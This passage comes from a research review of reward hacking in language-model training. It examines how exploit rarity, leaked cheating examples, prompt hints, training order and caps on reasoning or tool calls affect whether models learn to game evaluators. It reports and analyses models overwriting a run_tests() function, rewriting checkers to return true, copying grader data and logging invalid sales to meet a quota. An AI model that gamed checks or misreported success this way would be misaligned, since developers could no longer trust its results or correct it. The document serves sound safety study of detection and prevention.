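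Real models share parameters across problems, so learning an exploit on problems a model can't solve can also make the exploit more likely on problems it can solve. Whether a rare exploit becomes dominant should therefore depend on both how rare it is and how often honest attempts succeed. The reward curve won't show which is becoming more common, because the evaluator gives exploits and correct answers the same score.

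### An exploit that starts at 0.09%

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. They didn't tell it that any function it defined with that name would replace the real tests.

Before training, the model used this exploit, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. Each training step had 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems, so at that rate the model would produce about one hack or attempt every four steps. Reward hacking became dominant after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time. Each run took about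 three hours on four high-end processors.

The exploit was rare, but at its starting rate of 0.09% of rollouts, the first 80 steps would still contain about 18 hacks or attempts. For hacks to reach half of all rollouts in 80 to 100 steps, their odds have to grow by an average of only 7 to 9% per step.

The average wait for early hits grows in proportion to the exploit's rarity, while the time needed to amplify them grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the average wait for a hack at the starting rate would rise from about four steps to 43. But if the odds then grew by 8% a step, covering the extra factor of ten would take only about 30 more steps.

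The prompt included the function's name, which a designer practising knowledge restriction would hide. A model that had to guess the name would presumably replace the tests less often at first. But more information didn't always lead to more hacking. With a prompt that explained in more detail how the function should behave, the model ended up hacking only about 21% of the time. The researchers ran that version once, so the difference may be partly luck.

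Making the exploit unreliable didn't always stop it either. In some runs the researchers penalised hacks using a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. A hack it caught earned 0.5 points, the same as a wrong answer in the right format, while a hack it missed earned 3.5. Hacks earned 0.8 points on average, still more than a wrong answer, and in one of these runs hacking became the dominant behaviour.

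### Words that earn a secret bonus

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly tests rarity. The company, which runs a platform for training AI models, had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, write stories about an ancient forest. Stories containing a particular word earned a bonus that the prompt never mentioned. Each run had 100 steps of 128 rollouts, or 12,800 rollouts. The table adds the number of stories that would contain the word if its starting rate never changed.

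| Word | Share of stories before training | Expected number in 12,800 | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 20 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 40 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 60 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 200 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1,000 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 10,700 | 0 |

Prime Intellect's results don't support its general conclusion that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits are merely slow. Even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in the run at its starting rate, so none of the words tested had an Np far below 1. If a word appeared in one story in a million, the chance of seeing it in 12,800 stories would be at most 1.3%, unless training on other things made it more common first. The company's conditions for reward hacking also include some variation in the bonus within a batch, and the bonus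 doesn't vary if no story contains the word.

The starting rates for the rarest words are also very uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640, so the figures for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" probably come from one, two and three sightings in 640 stories. A single sighting is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The table is good evidence that words already present in a few stories per thousand can take over quickly, but it can't show how the delay grows for rarer words.

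The price of a run matters more to the argument than the table's missing rows. Prime Intellect puts the cost of one run at $0.64. At that price per rollout, a million rollouts would cost $50 and a billion would cost $50,000. A one-in-a-million exploit would very probably go undiscovered in the company's experiment, but a developer could easily afford a run large enough to find it.

A secret bonus also differs from replacing the tests, because the model can earn it on top of the reward for the task. A story with the word always beats an equally good story without it. Honest work can still slow the exploit by giving training something else to reinforce, as the company found when it asked for short passages about exercise and secretly rewarded the word "silver". It changed how hard the open part of the task was:

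- When a passage had to satisfy every formatting rule to earn any open reward, the model almost never managed it, and "silver" reached half of all passages in 38 steps.
- When only the easiest rule applied, the model satisfied it from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps.
- When seven rules applied and the model got credit for each one, it could improve gradually, and "silver" took 77 steps.

One attempt to block the exploit made it spread faster. The company added a rule against the letter "v", which any passage containing "silver" breaks. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the model's open reward soon stopped rising and the bonus was the main thing left to gain.

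Warnings had a similar effect. "Silver" took off at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 64 without it. On a model three times the size, the figures were 53 and 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, even in a sentence that forbids them. These were only a few runs on small models, but they show a practical problem for knowledge restriction, because a designer who warns a system against an exploit has to reveal something about it.

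### An exploit that takes several steps of reasoning

A designer can also leave the exploit available but make it harder to use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the answer. In the simplest version, the prompt stated the answer directly, such as "12". In other versions, it gave an expression that took one to three steps to work out, such as 3 × 3 + 3.

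The model reached a nearly perfect score within a few training steps when it could copy the answer. Each extra step of reasoning delayed the exploit, but the reward still ended up close to the maximum of 1.0 in every version.

These versions probably made the exploit more laborious but not much harder to notice. The prompt apparently introduced the hint as the correct answer, and a few steps of arithmetic are usually much easier than a hard mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues think models hack when the exploit is easier to explore than the task. If so, models might get reward faster by working honestly when the hint is harder to decode than the problem is to solve. However, their hardest hint took only three steps to decode.

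The delay also made the hack easier to detect. When the model had to work out the hint, it tended to do so in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before its answer. A much larger model reading that reasoning could then detect the hack, though it often missed hacks in which the smaller model simply copied the answer. A developer who watches training closely may therefore benefit from an exploit that takes longer to use.

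Other experiments in the same paper used flaws that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the evaluator accepted any negative number as a correct answer, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers. Wang and colleagues kept training each model until it scored better than one trained without the flaw, so these experiments show that models can find an undisclosed exploit but don't measure how often they would within a fixed budget. In one run, only about a quarter of the problems contained a hint, and the model still learned to use it on those problems.

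### What 1.2% of cheating examples can do

Knowledge restriction can fail before reinforcement learning begins if examples of an exploit get into the data used to prepare the model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that equals the target and uses each number once. It also gets the code that checks the answer, and it returns both the puzzle file and the checker. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the checker to accept any answer.

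Nothing about this evaluator was secret, but only two of the eight models learned to hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle. Each had well over 100,000 rollouts, so too few attempts probably don't fully explain this. Either these models cheated extremely rarely, or honest solutions became common quickly enough to outcompete cheating, but the reported results don't show which.

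Developers often prepare a small model by training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, for example by making the checker always return "true". It tended to do this when it couldn't find a real solution. These solutions passed the filter because it used the same flawed metric.

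This small leak affected the models very differently. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had not hacked before, but after imitating these solutions they reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples, about 190 in all, and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. This is the best evidence in these experiments that knowledge restriction can work, because the model, the exploit and the reinforcement learning were unchanged.

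However, someone has to identify the cheating examples. That's easy for arithmetic, where a program can check whether the expression equals the target. It's much harder for tasks where the metric is the only quick check, and those are the tasks where people most need to worry about exploits.

The examples also affected which exploit the model used. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without any examples, always changed the target. The cheating also spread beyond the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on the visible tests in 3% of its passing solutions before any of this training and in 38% after it.

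Khalifa and colleagues varied the size of the leak by making sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Hacking generally started earlier when more examples contained cheating. For Llama 3.2 3B, the final hacking rate was about 80% in all three cases, so a smaller leak only delayed the hacking. For Qwen2.5-3B and a coding model of the same size, the 5% sets led to final rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45 to 52% for the larger leaks.

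The share of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after it saw roughly 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached 80% after it saw 100 among 2,000. Honest examples may even have made Qwen2.5-3B hack less. It hacked about 60% of the time with no examples of either kind, and a third as often after a set in which 95% of the examples were honest.

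### Describing an exploit to the model

A leak can also be a description of an exploit, without demonstrations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compared two ways of giving models this knowledge. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, used two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known exploits, one of which was to exit the program with a success code before the tests could run.

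Before reinforcement learning, models with no information about the exploits never used them. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most of the training settings. In another condition, the prompt gave no hints, and the models got their information about the exploits from about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

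Even with the documents, the models didn't find the exploits easily. Golechha and colleagues had to adjust the training to encourage exploration, partly by increasing the number of attempts at each problem. They also found that harder problems led to more consistent hacking, especially in the more capable models. So even after the models had learned about the exploits, hacking still depended on the search budget and on competition from honest solutions.

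Their comparison suggests that general knowledge of an exploit, picked up from reading, is less of a problem than a reminder in the prompt. This is encouraging because designers can control a prompt much more easily than what a model has read. But they compared ways of supplying the knowledge, so the results don't show what the same training would do to a model that had none.

### Runs in which the exploit didn't take over

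*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, while others were hard for the best open coding models. Each problem included a clue, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

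The group mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. It tried many variations, including changing the mix of exploits, adjusting the training settings, and giving models feedback and a second attempt. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. It did not become common in any run the group could afford. Part of the slow increase was spurious, because some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

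Within EleutherAI's budgets, not telling the models to look for exploits was enough to keep hacking rare. This result deserves as much weight as the successful demonstrations. The models came from the same family as Qwen3-4B, which took up to 100 steps to learn to replace its tests. These larger models also had access to the clues.

The variety of exploits may be part of the explanation. The 26 kinds are spread over about 750 problems, so each applies to only about 29 on average. When a model happens to find one, the reward makes that exploit more likely, but it works on few other problems. In the test-replacing experiment, a single exploit worked on all 992 problems, so each success reinforced an exploit the model could use on every other problem.

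EleutherAI suggests instead that when Qwen3 models learn to hack on one problem, the tendency doesn't readily carry over to others. The group fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen3 used fewer than 5%.

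This makes GPT-OSS look like the riskier family, but in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, GPT-OSS was the family that failed to hack after reading about exploits. The two results needn't conflict, because EleutherAI's models had imitated working examples of hacks, while the models in the other study had read descriptions. Still, the results together make it hard to call a model resistant without specifying what it has seen.

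EleutherAI's runs don't show what a larger budget would have done. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) addressed that question for the test-replacing exploit by training Qwen3-4B on easier problems and then doubling the length of training.

The model initially solved problems in the standard dataset about 20% of the time, and those in the easy dataset 49% of the time. All ten runs on the standard dataset ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy dataset. Hacking also started about 70 steps later, on average, in the easy runs.

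Wong and colleagues extended the ten easy runs from 400 steps to 800, and hacking rates hardly changed in any of them. If the easy problems had only delayed the exploit, the extra training should have led to more hacking. In the runs without hacking, the model seems to have settled permanently on honest solutions.

It is unlikely that the model found the exploit too rarely to learn it. At 256 rollouts a step, 400 steps produce 102,400 rollouts, which would include about 90 hacks or attempted hacks at a starting rate of 0.09%. The starting rate may have been somewhat different on the easy problems, but it would have to be far lower for the model never to find the exploit. The model probably did find it, but training reinforced honest solutions faster. In a group of 16 attempts, a hack has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only success, but only 1 if there are also seven correct solutions.

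With only ten runs on each dataset, luck could account for some of the difference between ten and six (p-value of about 0.09 on a standard exact test). The later start is much less likely to be luck (p-value below 0.001).

### When restriction delays an exploit and when it prevents one

If the model comes across an exploit several times during training, and the exploit earns more than what the model usually does instead, restriction only delays the exploit's takeover. This happened with the test-replacing exploit on hard problems, the bonus words, and the hints that took a few steps to decode. In all three, training was long enough for the model to find the exploit many times early on, so making it somewhat rarer or more laborious did little more than postpone the takeover.

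Rarity can prevent an exploit if the model is unlikely to find it before training ends. In a run of 102,400 rollouts, keeping the chance of even one hit below 1% requires a hit rate of at most about one in 10 million. The test-replacing exploit started out roughly 9,000 times more common than that. None of these experiments measured a starting rate near the level where the sampling bound gives real protection, so they don't test it.

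The bound also depends on the hit rate staying low until the first hit, and training can change that rate as a side effect. When Prime Intellect rewarded stories containing "Tuesday", the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, though neither word was rewarded. An exploit could become more common in the same way before it is ever rewarded.

Honest solutions can also keep a model from adopting an exploit that it does come across. The easy-dataset runs are the clearest example, and the six models that learned the number puzzle without cheating may be another. In these cases, the exploit's hit rate matters less than how it compares with the success rate of honest work. Withholding the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B probably worked both because it made cheating rare and because the model still had thousands of honest examples to learn from.

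Knowledge restriction can therefore backfire if it makes the task harder. Hiding the tests, for instance, removes information that helps a model debug its code. Suppose a restriction makes an exploit ten times rarer but makes honest solutions twenty times rarer. The model will take longer to find the exploit, which a designer who measured only the delay would count as an improvement. But there will be half as many honest solutions per exploit as before, and when the model does find the exploit, it will more often be the only success in its group.

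## Whether the discovery time can be known in advance

A search budget protects a metric only if the designer knows that the budget is well below the amount of search needed to find an exploit. In most of the training experiments, researchers had planted the exploit or already knew about it, so they could count how often it appeared. A designer with a new evaluator has to estimate that rate before the search begins, often without having seen an exploit.

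### What clean trials establish

If each of n independent trials has probability p of finding an exploit, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Any p above 3/n would produce at least one exploit with more than 95% probability, so if the trials find none, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that later attempts are unlikely to find an exploit takes many more clean trials than there will be attempts. To keep the chance of a hit in a million attempts below 1%, p has to be at most about one in 100 million, and the upper bound on p, 3/n, gets that low only when n is 300 million. A 1% risk always requires 300 clean trials per later attempt. At $105 per attempt, which is what the best model cost on *OWE-Bench*, 300 million trials would cost $31.5 billion. At the price of Prime Intellect's small rollouts,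 they would cost $15,000.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a tester who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails. After a period t₀ without failures, the chance that the program survives a further period t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

For a 99% chance of surviving a million more attempts, t₀ must be 99 million. This is lower than 300 million because it averages over the plausible hit rates, whereas the rule of three is based on the highest of them. A tester with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could stop sooner, but nearly all of the tester's confidence would have to come from those reasons rather than from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will last another million. The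 tester would essentially have to believe in those odds before the test began.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for one failure. Language models are easier to test because copies are easy to make and many attempts take seconds. But Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate, and they note that a changing rate is even harder to measure because testers need an estimate for each point in time. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the hit rate, so even 300 million clean trials of the starting model wouldn't establish the rate for the model after 50 training steps.

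The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the trials. If the 300 million trials are split equally among 1,000 tasks, each task gets 300,000, and the bound for any one task is one in 100,000. A customer who runs a million attempts at that task gets no useful assurance.

### Provoking rare exploits and correcting for it

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials. The tester alters the model so that exploits become common, samples from the altered version, and gives each exploit a weight that corrects for the alteration. If the original model would produce output x with probability P(x) and the altered one with probability Q(x), the estimated hit rate from n samples is

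(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the samples that are exploits.

For example, if the alteration makes every exploit a million times more likely, each one counts as a millionth of a hit. A hundred exploits in 1,000 samples then give an estimated rate of one in 10 million. Plain sampling would need tens of millions of trials to measure that rate.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the alteration doesn't boost all exploits equally. Suppose a model can reach an exploit in two ways. It deliberately attacks the evaluator once in a billion attempts, and finds the exploit by accident once in 100,000. The altered model attacks deliberately one time in ten, but has the accident only once in 10 million. In a test of 1,000 samples, the exploits found will almost certainly all be deliberate attacks, and the estimated hit rate will be about one in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low. About one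 test in 10,000 will include an accident, which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 10%. The average over all possible tests is correct, but nearly every individual test gives an estimate that is far too low, with no visible sign of the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights a tester sees cannot rule out important routes that the samples missed. They call this problem under-coverage.

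The method can work well when under-coverage is mild. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to harmful requests. They altered the models' internal activations to make refusals less likely, and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for harmful-answer rates down to about one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may not predict the rate for another.

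Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which plain sampling would need about 100 billion trials to be accurate to 10%. In their main tests, the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing in a small model's output. They could check these estimates because a model's next-word probabilities give an accurate reference value even for words it almost never writes. For the smaller model and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. But the tester knew exactly which word to make more likely, and testers usually have no equivalent target for an exploit. Yang and colleagues also point out that their method cannot recover routes to the event that the signal guiding the alteration misses.

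A tester can also extrapolate from test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour, and projects how the highest of those probabilities will grow as the number of queries rises. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. They might suit a finished model with many users, but they don't account for a model that is still learning.

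### A test on coding exploits

EleutherAI, which had struggled to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning, tried importance sampling on a model trained to hack by imitation. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some kinds of coding exploit and watched whether the model began to use other kinds. It estimated the rate of those other exploits at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) in four steps.

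1. Fine-tune another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, called the donor, on solutions that use the exploits, with no reasoning attached.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the opening words of its reasoning.
3. Start the model under study with one of those openings, let it finish, and check whether the result is an exploit.
4. Weight each exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening unprompted, relative to the donor.

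EleutherAI compared the estimates with the rates it measured by plain sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate of 2.9 in 10,000. The measured rate came from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even if that rate was ten times too high, the estimate was still thousands of times too low. A developer who trusted the estimate would expect a 0.03% chance of any exploit in 100,000 attempts, while the measured rate implies about 29 exploits. The weights can also make an estimate too high, as the impossible 140% at checkpoint 76 shows.

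The early estimates failed because they relied on openings in which the donor set out to exploit the checker, while most early exploits were apparently accidents in which the model's code happened to fool it. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the measured exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such words. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

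Four kinds of more complicated exploits, which appeared only later in training, fit this explanation. At checkpoint 25, their estimated rate was 0.081% and their measured rate was 0.099%. This is only weak support because the estimates for all kinds of exploits were improving by then.

Restricting knowledge may do little to prevent accidental exploits like these. A test that provokes deliberate exploits therefore mainly measures the kind that restriction is most likely to reduce.

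The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. With checkpoints up to about the fourteenth training step, ranking by slope placed all six that exceeded 10% above all ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI hadn't trained to exploit anything, so the task was mostly to distinguish two very different kinds of training. EleutherAI says the result may not carry over to a single reinforcement learning run, where the outcome is uncertain.

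### Warning signs during a run

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a warning sign that appeared before hacking in actual reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions that exploited the flaws and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how. The warning score was the share of solutions for which other AI models rated all three answers highly.

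The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. At checkpoints where the score was high but the model was hacking in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the hacking rate averaged 37% twenty steps later. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe their own runs, so the forty steps of warning may not hold elsewhere.

They also showed that a model's history can change how long hacking takes to return. After hacking had become common, they trained the model for 80 steps with an accurate reward. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but the warning score barely moved. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 from the original starting point. A developer who judged the retrained model by its low hacking rate, or by how long the original took, would expect hacking to return much later than it did.

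### Simulating a training run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before training starts, the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. The prediction is for a particular recipe, meaning a starting model, an order of problems, a learning rate and a number of rollouts per problem.

SimHack tracks the probabilities of three behaviours for each problem (a correct solution, a hack, and anything else) instead of simulating the model's billions of parameters. It estimates the starting probabilities by sampling from the untrained model, then repeats a short cycle.

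1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step.
2. Draw the outcome of each rollout at random from the current probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

If S is the table of current probabilities and B the batch of outcomes, the updated table is proportional to

α(B) × S + β(B),

with the multiplication done entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do. The β term adds new tendencies, so a hack that earns reward on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. (The working version applies the same kind of update to log-odds.) Deng and colleagues fit α and β to the step-by-step outcomes of a few real training runs, called reference runs. They then simulate a new recipe 100 times to get a range of onset times.

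The data come from 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models, covering 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. Most runs used the test-replacing exploit on LeetCode problems. The rest used a setting in which the model could pass by hard-coding answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies widely between repeated runs. The ten reference runs used about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model.

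SimHack's average error of 11.3% includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had zero error. Hacking probably never became dominant in those runs, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset. Correctly predicting that hacking won't become dominant is useful, but it is little evidence that a method can predict when hacking will start. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

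For safety, the runs that start hacking earliest matter more than the median run. Half of all runs start hacking before the median onset, so a budget set there fails half the time. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which 20% of runs would have started hacking, but SimHack's predictions were hardly better than those from five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%. A designer who wants a 1% risk needs to know the step by which 1% of runs have started hacking, and ten real runs per recipe are far too few to check such a prediction.

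A model's hacking rate before training did not determine when onset came, so a designer could not predict the delay even from a perfect measurement of that rate. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different training recipes.

Hacking began earlier when Deng and colleagues drew more rollouts for each problem. They tried 16, 32 and 64, and suggest that larger groups make a rare hack more likely to turn up and be reinforced. Part of the effect may come from measuring time in training steps, since a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as one with 16.

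The order of problems also affected onset. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because it left the hard problems, where correct solutions are rare, until the end. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four better orders, and in real training their onset came 96.6% later on average than that of four simpler orders. One of the simpler orders put the most hackable problems first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. A delay is still useful to a designer who can predict onset and stop training before it. When training was stopped at onset, the chosen orders also produced slightly more correct solutions.

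### Exploits that nobody has labelled

SimHack needs reference runs on problems from the same pool, because it fits separate numbers for each problem and has none for a new problem. Someone must also label the hacks in those runs. Deng and colleagues could do this because they knew the loopholes and had full test suites that the exploits failed.

The forecast also depends on seeing the exploit before training. For the test-replacing exploit, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million in total, roughly 20 times as many rollouts as in a 200-step training run. When a behaviour never appears in the samples, SimHack replaces its zero probability with a small positive number, so the forecast for an unseen exploit would depend partly on a number someone chose. By the rule of three, an exploit absent from a million samples could still have a hit rate as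 high as 3 in a million. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once in a 200-step run would be about 14%, even if training did not make it more common.

Importance sampling also depends on knowing the exploits. EleutherAI's donor learned from worked examples of the exploits whose rates EleutherAI wanted to estimate. Accurate rates for those exploits would not show how high the rate could be for an exploit nobody had thought of, just as the estimates of HAWK's strength covered only the attacks that cryptographers knew.

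Plain sampling can cover unknown exploits, because a tester can count any attempt that scores well but fails the real task, whatever method it used. The tester needs a check more reliable than the metric. If the metric is the only check, the tester cannot tell an exploit from real success, and 300 million apparently clean trials put no upper limit on the hit rate.

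## Tests of agents given more reasoning, more turns or more attempts

During training, finding an exploit once by chance can change the model's weights and make it more likely to find the exploit again. A finished agent's weights stay fixed while it works, and its search is limited by how many tokens it may use for reasoning, how many turns it may take with its tools, or how many times it may play the same game. A designer who caps these assumes that tighter limits will make the agent exploit the metric less often.

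### More reasoning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested that assumption in eight settings. In one, an agent that records sales is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale. In another, one of the articles the agent has to summarise is missing, but an invented summary passes because the checker checks only the answer's format.

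They ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited the settings more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, all six rates would rise by chance only about once in 64 tries, so the effect is probably real, but it is weak. For three of the models, high effort allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning and low effort allowed 2,480. A model that found exploits at a small constant rate per token and used its whole allowance would find them about six times as often at high effort.

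Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. With more reasoning, the Claude models met the sales quota through invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

Extra reasoning can increase cheating by giving a model more chances to notice that a checker looks only at the format, and to work out how to exploit that. It can also reduce cheating by giving a model that is initially inclined to cheat time to reconsider. A cap on reasoning should therefore help against exploits that take planning, but may do harm when the model is inclined to cheat from the start.

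These results reflect models' willingness to use exploits more than their ability to find them, because the researchers deliberately made many of the exploits easy to carry out. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt tells the model which wrong answer will score highly.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a much larger effect on a single benchmark. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The evaluator checked only whether the answer gave every train the right label, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, much like the lookup table in the booking-reference example. GPT-5-mini used such shortcuts 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

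It is odd that such a simple exploit needed more reasoning. Perhaps the model settled for a wrong rule at low effort, but at high effort noticed that its rules failed and fell back on listing the trains by name. Across all the models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder ten of the benchmark's twenty levels and only 40 from the easier ten, which fits that explanation. Helff and colleagues detected the shortcuts by renaming the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. If an evaluator scored answers on the renamed trains, the list would fail however much reasoning the model used.

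*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that asking partly misaligned models to reason step by step strengthened internal signals associated with reward hacking in Llama and Falcon, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen.

### Caps that stop honest work first

Many exploits take less work than the honest solution, so a tight cap on effort blocks the honest solution first. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. It cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and checks whether the answer already passes, because a model that is hacking tends to pass early.

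*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a task in which an agent has to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the files, came across a folder of the grader's own data, and copied the answers in two calls. A cap of five calls would have allowed the exploit and blocked the honest solution.

Tightening a cap can push agents towards exploits. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the agent could open a file containing the word or use a bug in the game's code. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to as few as two. They made two other puzzles harder by adding pieces to move or shuffling the tiles more, without tightening any cap. Exploitation rose with difficulty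 for most models and games. The cap in Wordle applied only to guesses, and the agent could look through the files without using any up, so a lower cap made honest play harder without making the exploit harder to find.

The hard versions of the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* fit the same pattern. They have more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same exploits. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 in the standard versions. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the tighter limits.

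### Longer chains of tasks

The same benchmark joins tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task uses the output of the one before. Agents rarely used exploits in chains of one or two tasks, and somewhat more often in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five tasks and then levelled off.

If each task carried the same small chance of an exploit, more turns alone would raise the rate steadily, without a jump. But the fifth task in every family is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. On the earlier tasks, the agent can test its own work. Hiding the data may have encouraged exploits by leaving the agent with no honest way to tell whether it had succeeded.

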